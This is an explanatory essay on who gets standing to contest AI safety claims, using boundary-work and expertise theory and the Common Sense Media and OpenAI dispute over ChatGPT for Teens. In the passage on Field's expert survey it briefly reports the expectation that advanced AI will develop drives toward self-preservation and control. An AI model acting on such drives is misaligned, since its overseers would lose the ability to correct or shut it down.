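# Who gets standing to contest safety and harm claims about AI systems

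## What standing means in a dispute about AI harm

A person or group has standing in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) when the other parties treat their challenge as one they must hear and answer. Companies that build AI systems make claims about them, such as that a chatbot is safe for teenagers or that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Researchers, campaign groups and governments contest many of these claims and make others about bias, misuse or catastrophe. The parties argue over the evidence and over who should have standing. Some would give it to people with technical competence, some to the people who bear the harm, and some to independent bodies that answer to the public.

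Arguments about standing are much older than AI. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, describes one from Edinburgh in the early 1800s. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. George Combe, their most vocal Scottish advocate, also held that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an "exact" one, and that Hamilton's measurements were therefore irrelevant.

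Besides arguing about the cerebellum, Hamilton and Combe argued about who may judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. Combe answered that most experts had already declared their contempt for phrenology and could not judge it fairly, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. Hamilton saw no use in putting the question to a public he considered ignorant and unable to follow the finer points.

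Combe lost the dispute. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the city's School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. He could still argue his case, but Edinburgh's scientists no longer had to reply.

### Standing, truth and belief

Combe lost standing and was also wrong, but the two are different. An idea can get a hearing even when the person who argued for it is excluded. Gieryn adds that physiological psychologists later adopted some of phrenology's ideas without ever accepting Combe.

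In a recent dispute about AI and water, a critic with no official position was right. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in her book *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times the water the local population consumed. The blogger Andy Masley objected in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that the true figure was about a fifth of the city's use, which meant the book was off by a factor of 4,500. Hao (2025) traced much of the error to a Chilean government document that gave litres instead of cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the comparison was off by a factor of 1,000. Hao published a correction thanking "reader Andy Masley".

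Undark (2025), republishing a WIRED article, introduced the same man as head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and calculation.) Neither description bears on the arithmetic, which anyone with the document could check. Masley has since gained a wider audience, and in Bateman and Masley (2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he argues that data centres do not use especially large amounts of resources. That is a far wider claim, and the units in one Chilean document do little to support it.

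A group can also have standing without being believed. In October 2026 the American nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT was unsafe for under-18s. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that the company welcomed "rigorous independent evaluation" but did not think this evaluation reflected how its safeguards work in practice. OpenAI then answered the findings one at a time, but the group persuaded it of very little.

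Legal standing is the narrower right to bring a particular case before a court. A parent whose child was harmed may have it without knowing anything about how a language model works. A researcher who discovered the fault but wasn't harmed by it may have no case to bring, even if the company's engineers are paying full attention to the researcher.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that evidence could refute a theory. No proposal has won general agreement, but people still draw the line every day, as when the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. In 1983, Gieryn set aside the search for such a property and studied how scientists draw the line in public, a practice he called boundary-work. Scientists attribute selected characteristics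 to science, including its methods, practitioners and values, "for purposes of constructing a social boundary" that excludes some other activity. Authority, jobs and money depend on which side of that boundary people are placed.

His main example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century and campaigned for public support of science when scientific careers were scarce. Tyndall's rivals were the Church, which had intellectual authority and a strong influence on education, and engineers and craftsmen, who many Britons believed had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists.

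When Tyndall argued against religion, he described science as useful and empirical. He said scientists check their theories against observable facts and respect no other authority. He encouraged a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one chosen hospital and to compare death rates before and after, though nobody ran the experiment. When he argued against engineers, he described science as theoretical, because scientists look behind the facts for causes, whereas brewers had learned by long experience "the conditions, not the reasons, of success". He also said that scientists wanted knowledge for its own sake, while mechanics wanted money. He had used practical usefulness to prove the worth of science against religion, but now treated it as a rather unworthy thing to ask of science.

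Tyndall had a practical reason for the switch. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that if science mattered only for its industrial applications, the government could leave industrialists to pay for it. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science is both theoretical and empirical, pure and applied, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side suited his argument at the time.

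Tyndall used boundary-work to extend scientists' authority into areas that others controlled, and Gieryn finds two other uses for it. The Edinburgh anatomists used it to secure a monopoly, by dismissing a rival who also claimed to be a scientist as a pseudo-scientist. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences used it in 1982 to protect researchers' autonomy. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research and wanted tighter controls on its circulation. The panel answered that universities produce basic knowledge, that very little of the leakage came from them, and that the government should look to equipment sales and espionage instead. It drew a sharp line between basic and applied science to keep the government out, but blurred that line when discussing funding, reminding legislators that American technological leadership rests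 on basic research.

Gieryn expected the same style of argument between specialties within a science, and in AI research each side uses it against the other. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a common argument that many leading safety researchers do not write code and are therefore unqualified to judge the risk. The survey replies that this is authority bias and that some of the best-qualified people are the most worried, but the second point is itself an appeal to authority. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), in turn, classes accomplished AI researchers who comment on safety without having worked on it as "Wrong Experts."

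Some evidence supports that second boundary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. It also found that 58% did not know the term scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. The paper suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The results are weak support for this explanation, because people who already take the risk seriously have more reason to read about it, which alone would produce a correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism.

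### Credibility contests

In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) turned to disputes in which rivals use boundary-work against each other, after scientific claims have moved from the laboratory to courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. To decide whom to believe, people there use what he calls cultural maps, rough pictures of where science ends and ideology, faith or nonsense begins. His cases include cold fusion, organic farming and phrenology, and he finds no stable criterion that settles them all.

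He called these occasions credibility contests. *Credibility Contests* (Erikainen and Stewart, 2020) explains that each party claims its own knowledge is authoritative and dismisses contrary claims as untrustworthy or inaccurate. Usually all the parties appeal to science but disagree about what science is or what it has found, so science keeps its prestige whoever wins. Erikainen and Stewart applied the idea to 290 news items about home-made masks, tests and treatments in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that by sorting credible people and remedies from fringe ones, news outlets helped determine which measures the public took up. *Beyond regulatory compression*, a paper on the regulation of health research, says that critics in debates over credibility usually ask whether a finding contradicts accepted theory, whether others can replicate it, and whether the researcher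 has a financial or political motive.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends warnings of AI catastrophe against academics who had dismissed them as fearmongering. It points out that some of the field's leading scientists had raised the concerns and that they were "not fringe figures". It then recommends scepticism towards people who are overly dismissive of the risk, even when they are experts too. The paper seems to treat expertise as a reason to take a warning seriously, but not as a reason to accept a dismissal. It also makes an argument that readers can judge without knowing who wrote it. Wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one, so people who want to set a warning aside should have to meet a higher standard of proof.

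Gieryn explains how people win authority but does not say who is right, and this limits any argument that builds on his method. He leaves the merits of the 1982 recommendations to "the public and its legislators". His account of Edinburgh also does not depend on what the cerebellum actually does, because the anatomists would have had the same professional reasons to shut Combe out if phrenology had been true. Showing that someone is engaged in boundary-work therefore does not refute their claim, since "You are not qualified to judge this" can be correct even when it protects the speaker's income.

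### The parties

Developers are the companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Technical researchers study or build these systems at universities, independent laboratories or developers. Civil-society groups, such as Common Sense Media, are organisations outside government and business that speak for a public cause or for the people affected. Public bodies include regulators, legislatures, courts and government testing institutes.

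Two research communities cut across these categories. AI safety focuses mainly on misuse, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and catastrophic risk from capable AI, up to human extinction, which its members call existential risk. AI ethics focuses mainly on accountability and on discrimination and other harms to people from AI in use. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts roughly these two labels "for the sake of convenience" and describes the communities arguing with each other on social media, at conferences, in preprints and through public wagers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* connects the safety community with effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and treats AI ethics as a parallel community that people often set against AI safety.

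People disagree about how deep the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety goes. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) traces it to the belief that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources, and argues that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. It proposes that both fields join forces against the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

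People use the word "safety" in different ways. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus on which research topics belong under it, and official documents also differ. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares two American examples. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among its safety concerns, while California's bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT, uses "safety" in the ordinary sense of consumer product safety.

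One person can belong to several of these groups at once. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Guillaume Lajoie, argues that a focus on extinction may draw attention away from dangers AI poses to society today, a familiar position in AI ethics. Richards and Lajoie are university professors. Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google and founded a research team there, so he is both a developer's executive and a technical researcher. Both descriptions are accurate, so an opponent who wants to discount the essay can introduce him as an executive, while an ally can introduce him as a researcher.

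### Four kinds of claim

"Is this system safe?" usually combines several questions. One is about measured fact, meaning what somebody has observed or counted and others could in principle check. Another is about what will happen, which requires a forecast. The other two require judgements about whether some outcome counts as harm and what risk is acceptable. The ChatGPT dispute involves all four.

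When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised that the product would alert parents to dangerous chats, let them control a Study mode, and behave less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product "Unacceptable Risk", based on more than 4,000 prompts tested before and after the launch.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. According to Fried, the testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that much of this testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Timestamps and someone who knows how the linking works would do much to settle that question, but a parent's opinion would not help.

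The testers also found that ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where they thought it should have. OpenAI countered that its larger-scale data showed hotline resources appearing more often for under-18s over the period. Both statements can be true, since a rise in referrals does not show what share of crises the system still misses. The testers' figure also depends on their judgment of when a referral was due, which is a question for clinicians more than engineers.

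The Institute also fears that the product will give parents false confidence. Robbie Torney, its colleague at Common Sense Media, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who take the announcements at face value will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. The 4,000 prompts cannot test whether those parents would then watch their children less closely, because that is a forecast about families. People who study how households use parental controls could say something useful about it. So could parents, whose knowledge of their own homes is a form of lay expertise, meaning relevant knowledge held without formal credentials in the field.

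Common Sense Media and OpenAI agree that a teenager can leave Study mode during the hours a parent has set. Common Sense Media treats this as a failed control, while OpenAI says it intended the flexibility after consulting education experts and teenagers. Further testing will not show whether a fifteen-year-old who skips to the answer has been harmed. Teachers, parents and teenagers can all speak to that question, and someone who can read the source code is no better placed to answer it.

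Even if everyone agreed on how many crises the system misses, what follows from the misses, and how much it helps with homework, they could still disagree about whether to keep all under-18s off ChatGPT, as the Institute asks. A parent can decide for one child, but deciding for every child in a country requires some other authority, which technical skill does not obviously confer. In the meantime, OpenAI made that decision by launching the product.

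Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how often disputes about AI rest on each kind of claim. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. Then they paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the pair settled everything else. On existential risk, causal beliefs made up about 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and evaluations 11%.

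The balance can look different on other subjects. Koçak and colleagues compared two guests on AI companions, Eugenia Kuyda, who builds them, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doubted that relieving loneliness with an artificial partner counts as the good in question, but he did not contest the reductions in loneliness that Kuyda had measured. Definitions and values seemed to weigh more heavily in the companionship debate as a whole, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

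Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, against about 9% of their factual ones. This makes it easy to treat people with authority on the facts as authorities on questions of value, where they have no special claim. The Institute's head, Tom Siegel, told Fried that "ChatGPT is not safe for kids to use," which combines a test result, a prediction and two value judgements. The low share of value conflict on existential risk should also be read cautiously, because Fridman's guests are mostly experts and people close to them, whose views are already heard. If people affected by AI systems object to what the experts count as harm, a study of those interviews would mostly miss their objections.

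## The case for judging by technical competence

Some people can answer a technical question better than others. For example, someone who knows how long ChatGPT takes to link a child's account to a parent's can help judge whether the Youth AI Safety Institute tested too early. The sociologist Harry Collins told an interviewer from NJSTS (2013), a Nordic journal of science studies, that if expertise made no difference, the interviewer could have put the same questions to anyone walking in the park.

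Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans wrote a well-known defence of this view, *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). The paper starts from a difficulty in their own field. For thirty years sociologists had been showing that experiments and observations do not end scientific disputes by themselves, and that scientists also rely on ordinary reasoning and on judgements about whom to trust. This made it hard to argue that the public should trust scientists on the grounds that they have special access to the truth. Collins and Evans argued from experience instead. People who have worked on a problem for years usually know more about it than others do, even if they have not yet reached the truth.

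They also had a practical reason. Politicians usually have to act before scientists agree, so they must choose whom to listen to before anyone can know who is right.

### Legitimacy and extension

Collins and Evans describe two competing problems. The problem of legitimacy is that people come to distrust decisions that certified experts make alone and in secret. Sociologists had responded by showing that people without credentials can also have useful knowledge, which is a reason to let more people in. But once credentials stop being the test, nothing limits who may join a technical decision, which is the problem of extension. In 2002 Collins and Evans granted that secretive experts were the more pressing problem, but said extension might become more pressing in the future.

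Two decades later, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) thought it had arrived. Their example in *Virtual diversity* is the scare over the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In the late 1990s the doctor Andrew Wakefield spread the idea that the vaccine could cause autism, partly through a paper in *The Lancet* that the journal took 12 years to retract. Some parents had watched autism appear in their child soon after the injection, and news outlets "balanced" their accounts against the scientific evidence. So many parents refused the vaccine that measles epidemics returned. These parents knew their own children far better than any epidemiologist did, but watching one child cannot show whether autism is more common among vaccinated children than among others.

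### Competence without credentials

Collins and Evans replace credentials with two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough skill to do the work of a field and add to it. Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to discuss it with practitioners, without being able to do the work. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. He then answered technical questions while posing as one of them, and nine judges compared his answers with a real physicist's. Seven could not tell which of the two was the physicist, and two picked Collins.

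Experience is a stricter test than a degree in some cases and a looser one in others. On this view, scientists speaking outside their specialism have no more technical authority than any other citizen. They learn about distant fields through simplified accounts from colleagues, journals and the news, so they often feel more certain than the specialists, who hear the counter-arguments every day.

People with no scientific credentials can qualify, as Collins and Evans think the Cumbrian sheep farmers did after the Chernobyl accident. They also see a case for treating stage magicians as specialists. When the immunologist Jacques Benveniste claimed that water keeps a kind of memory of molecules it once held, scientists brought in magicians, who know how people cheat. Collins and Evans worry, though, that scientists may use magicians to avoid the slow work of refuting a claim. They reject the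 term "lay expertise" as a contradiction, because people who know the subject are experts. Such people belong to small groups with unusual experience, so recognizing their expertise does not mean that everyone qualifies.

In the fishing village of Siribinha in Brazil, researchers learned from local fishers that the authorities' fishing restrictions did not match the local spawning season. Changing the dates helped both the fishers and the fish. Collins and colleagues take this as a model in which the scientists learn the fishers' way of talking and decide what to take from them, while the fishers do not have to become scientists. That arrangement is reasonable if the experts mainly want the truth, which Collins and colleagues regard as the defining aim of science. It is harder to defend when the people with the most technical knowledge work for the company that sells the product.

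A test of technical competence can also reduce the number of judges. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type it used to transport spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone who was not convinced by this never would be. Other experts pointed out that there were no rails beyond the point of impact and no wheels on the flask's wagon. Rails might have pierced the flask, and wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

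Later that year two American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to reduce fires. The aircraft burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure, though experts thought the fire was much less severe than it looked. In both cases the audience saw the event clearly but could not interpret it. Collins and Evans would have left the interpretation to experts, including experts from environmental and safety groups. People who watch a company demonstrate a new AI model, or see a screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving, are in much the same position as those audiences.

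### The technical phase and the political phase

Judging technical claims by competence does not mean that experts should make the decision. Collins and Evans separate a technical phase, about what is true of the world, from a political phase, about what people want. People earn a say in the technical phase through relevant expertise, and they can't send a stand-in because the skill is their own. Anyone with a stake has a say in the political phase, and can vote or send a lawyer. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) explain in *Expertise revisited II* that the phases are two aspects of one decision and can alternate, and that the political phase takes priority in a democracy.

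The phrenology dispute shows why Collins and Evans want to separate science from politics. The historian Steven Shapin found that the observations of Edinburgh's brain scientists tended to match their positions in the city's politics. Collins and Evans accept this, but say the anatomists would still have been wrong to consult local politicians about the structure of the brain. They think politics will get into science, but that scientists should keep trying to remove it.

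Their favourite example of a politician confusing the phases is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa refused to distribute antiretroviral drugs during the AIDS epidemic. Mbeki said that scientists disagreed about the drugs' safety, but the scientific consensus was strong and the argument was on the internet. Collins told NJSTS that Mbeki would have been entitled to acknowledge the consensus and still refuse, for reasons such as cost or avoiding dependence on Western drug companies. Voters could then have judged those reasons. This version of the competence view is modest, because it lets a government reject expert advice as long as it doesn't misreport what the experts think.

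### Who decides what the question is

*Social Studies of Science*, which had published the paper, ran several critical replies in 2003, including *Seasick on the Third Wave?* by Brian Wynne, who had done the original research on the sheep farmers. He restated his objection in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). Wynne says Collins and Evans assume that the argument is about who has expertise. He thinks people who object to a technology are often rejecting the question the experts have chosen to answer. Officials ask what the risks are, while members of the public may also be asking what the technology is for, or whether they can trust the institutions they will have to depend on. Officials who define the whole issue as one of risk will then attribute any objection to ignorance of the risk science.

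Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science in law and policy, wrote another of the replies, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She also argues for wider participation in defining the question in other work. In *Technologies of Humility*, she lists framing first among four things she wants governments to examine when they reconsider how officials, experts and citizens deal with one another. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, she argues that insisting on the superior authority of science will not restore public trust, and that more inclusive ways of framing policy questions can help.

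Wynne also denies that anyone can separate the two phases cleanly, because value judgements enter technical work while people are doing it. He gave an example in *Strife of Brian* (Antonsen and Nilsen, 2013). Around 1980 he worked at an international research institute in Austria that had published an influential computer study of the world's energy future. By his account, the study implied that the world should build a nuclear power station every two days for fifty years. Bill Keepin, who had worked in the institute's energy group, discovered that the elaborate model contributed nothing, since anyone could get the same results from the starting assumptions with a pocket calculator. The study had presented an assumed preference for nuclear power as a scientific finding.

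The case supports Wynne's claim that technical work can hide a political choice. It also supports Collins and Evans, because it took a former modeller to find the problem. The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks checked the criticism by sending it to scientific colleagues in the field, and backed Wynne and Keepin once he could find nothing wrong with it.

Collins and Evans answered their critics the same year in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). A decade later, in NJSTS, Collins was still dismissing Wynne's and Jasanoff's replies as "political bellowings", which does not answer their objection. Collins and colleagues gave a better answer in 2016 by separating political framing from technical formulation. Political framing means setting the questions and their priority. They assign it to the political phase and quote Wynne with approval: "the proper participants are in principle every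 democratic citizen." Technical formulation means working out which kinds of expertise a question needs once it has been framed, and they leave that to technical experts.

Collins and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Brent Spar, an oil installation that campaigners stopped its owner from sinking at sea. Everyone in the technical debate later agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological harm than bringing it ashore. Collins and colleagues think people may still want to keep the sea pure, regardless of the ecological effect, as long as they do not present that wish as a technical finding.

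This concedes most of what Wynne and Jasanoff asked for. A company that has its engineers check whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice has already excluded the question of whether teenagers should have an artificial companion at all, and engineers have no special claim to decide on that exclusion. The remaining disagreement is about technical formulation. Collins and colleagues admit that neither politicians nor experts reliably pick the right experts. They propose a panel of specialists and social scientists called "The Owls", but someone would still have to choose its members.

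### Which competence counts for AI

Critics who complain that many leading AI safety researchers do not write code are questioning those researchers' competence. In Collins and Evans's terms, these critics count only contributory expertise in building AI systems as expertise. The complaint has some merit, because people who have never trained a model can easily misunderstand what training does. In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others.

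Writing code is still a poor test, because a person can understand a technique well enough to criticise it without being able to carry it out. The test Collins took could check for that understanding. An AI company's engineers could put the same technical questions to a critic and a practising engineer without knowing which was which. If they could not tell the two apart, the critic would deserve a reply. That falls short of a right to decide, and Collins and colleagues think that people with only interactional expertise should often not have the professionals' powers. Some warnings also depend very little on code. A programmer has no obvious advantage in predicting, for example, that competing companies will cut corners on safety.

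The usual reply is that building AI systems does not make someone an expert in their dangers. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who notes that most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". Collins and Evans likewise give scientists no special authority outside their specialism. This argument would also deny special authority to some allies of the people who make it, such as famous machine-learning researchers who warn of catastrophe without having studied the subject.

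The comparison with cybersecurity assumes that AI safety is a body of real expertise. Security specialists can prove their expertise by breaking into a system, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting what AI systems far more capable than today's will do. Field's paper uses the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches to AI safety. In the engineering approach, researchers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. In the philosophical approach, they reason about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Experience of building models helps with the engineering approach, but it is less clear whose experience helps with the philosophical one, although its arguments can still be good or bad.

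Collins and Evans say people have to decide which fields count before asking who is an expert within one, but they admit to having almost nothing to say about how to decide. Their one suggestion is continuity, meaning that a sheep farmer's knowledge connects with a radiation ecologist's but an astrologer's does not. By that standard, research on how to supervise capable AI systems probably qualifies, since it deals with the systems that machine-learning researchers build. The case is weaker for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

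### What AI experts know about AI safety

Field tried to find out how much AI experts know about the arguments they accept or reject. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, at most ten people, worked on AI safety.

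Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale. Field counted respondents as unfamiliar with a term if they had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Term | Research area | Unfamiliar, all respondents | Unfamiliar, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
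| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The few safety researchers among the respondents may explain much of this correlation, since they know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried.

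The table is one reason to be cautious about Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. More than 40% of these experts were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, and a similar share were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, but few people would conclude that these experts cannot judge machine learning. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its name. Only 37% were familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", but about half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

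If ignorance caused the scepticism, supplying the arguments should reduce it. Field also tested this, by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the texts took under five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per text.

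Some of the written comments fit the opposite explanation, that sceptics do not study a field they reject. One respondent complained that a text extrapolated from a trend, and added, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." This respondent had read the argument and rejected it. But most respondents had not rejected the field. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Many of those who did not know the terms may never have needed them.

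A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone could pay a group of sceptical AI researchers to study the safety literature for several months, then compare them with similar researchers who did not study it. If the first group were still as sceptical as the second, their earlier unfamiliarity with the vocabulary would be a poor reason to dismiss them.

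## The case for hearing those who bear the harm

Most people harmed by AI systems know little about machine learning, so a test of technical competence would exclude them. Those who want them heard usually argue both that affected people know things experts do not, and that people deserve a say in decisions that may hurt them, regardless of what they know. The first argument supports hearing affected people only until experts have learned what they know. The second still applies after that, but it gives no extra weight to anyone's claims about the facts.

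### AIDS activists and drug trials

The best-known evidence for the argument from knowledge comes from medicine. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, studied the American activists who changed how researchers tested AIDS drugs. In the mid-1980s they demanded faster approval of experimental treatments and ran "buyers' clubs" that imported unproven ones. Faster approval helped little because there were so few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials. Demonstrations of more than a thousand people got officials' attention, but to criticise trial designs the activists also needed credibility with researchers. Epstein describes four tactics that gave them that credibility.

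Most important, the activists learned the language of biomedicine. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he found the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers and read it about ten times before it made sense. She recalled that researchers saw her mohawk and seven earrings and expected an ignorant street activist, but often took her concerns seriously once she spoke. The virologist Douglas Richman said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture, but came to regard him as a "very sophisticated important contributor". In Collins and Evans's terms, these activists had acquired interactional expertise.

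Activists also had to establish that they represented patients. A trial needs people who will enrol and follow its rules, so researchers had to deal with anyone who could say what patients wanted. The activists could also bring out hundreds of angry demonstrators, which helped.

Activists also combined ethical arguments with methodological ones. Early trials enrolled mainly middle-class white men. Activists said it was unfair to deny experimental drugs to women, minorities, drug users and people with haemophilia. They added, with support from some biostatisticians, that results from a narrow group might not hold for everyone who would later take the drug. Researchers who preferred uniform groups then had to answer both objections.

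Finally, activists took sides in an existing dispute among researchers. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on clinical trials, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which allow for the variation in ordinary medical practice. Activists backed the pragmatists. Terry Sutton, an activist, wanted to join a trial of a drug that he hoped would save his sight, but the trial excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Shortly before he died, he said that such rules punished people for seeking treatment early.

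Patients' own knowledge probably mattered most in this dispute. Activists reported that people lied to get into trials and secretly took other medicines once they were in. The strict rules were meant to keep the data clean, but they were driving patients to contaminate it without the researchers knowing.

The activists got researchers to widen the entry criteria for trials, recruit more varied subjects and let them take other medication. Activists also became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and sat on hospital review boards and drug companies' advisory boards. Their efforts led to a new definition of AIDS that included conditions affecting women with HIV.

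Other groups may find this hard to copy. The movement grew out of gay communities that already had organisations, money, political influence and many members who were doctors, scientists or other professionals. Most of its leaders were well-educated, middle-class white men, like most of the researchers they argued with. Welfare claimants who want to contest an algorithm would usually start with far fewer of these advantages.

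Success also divided the movement. Epstein borrows another scholar's distinction between "lay expert" activists, who sat on the committees, and "lay lay" activists, who did not. Resentment over who had access contributed to splits in several cities. Some leading activists later moved back towards fastidious trials because they wanted hard data on whether the existing drugs worked, and critics inside the movement accused them of being seduced by science. Epstein found little evidence that anyone had bought them off, and they may have changed their position because they had learned why researchers cared about clean data.

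### Sheep farmers and fallout

The Cumbrian sheep farmers whom Brian Wynne studied had fewer advantages, and at first nobody offered them a place on any committee. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern England, Wales and Scotland. The British government said there was no danger, but on 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, expecting the ban to last three weeks.

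Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. When a lamb eats clean grass, it excretes caesium, and the concentration in its meat halves about every 12 days. Officials had found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. At that rate, the meat would fall below the limit in about a week.

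The grass stayed contaminated. The scientists had relied on research into lowland clay soils, which bind caesium chemically and keep it out of plants. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so roots took it up and the lambs kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it did not lift the last restrictions until June 2012.

The farmers' expertise was in hill farming. Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures. The farmers knew that valley grass was scarce, and that extra lambs would strip it within days and damage the next year's breeding. One official suggested feeding the sheep imported fodder such as straw, which a farmer said no sheep would look at.

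Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce the contamination. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and compared the sheep that grazed there. Farmers warned that hill sheep are used to open country and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

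The mistake about the soil did the most damage, and Wynne does not report that any farmer spotted it. Some ecologists told his team that they had known the contamination would last and that the government had ignored their warnings. Listening to the farmers would have prevented a lot of bad advice about living with the ban, but predicting how long it would last required other scientists.

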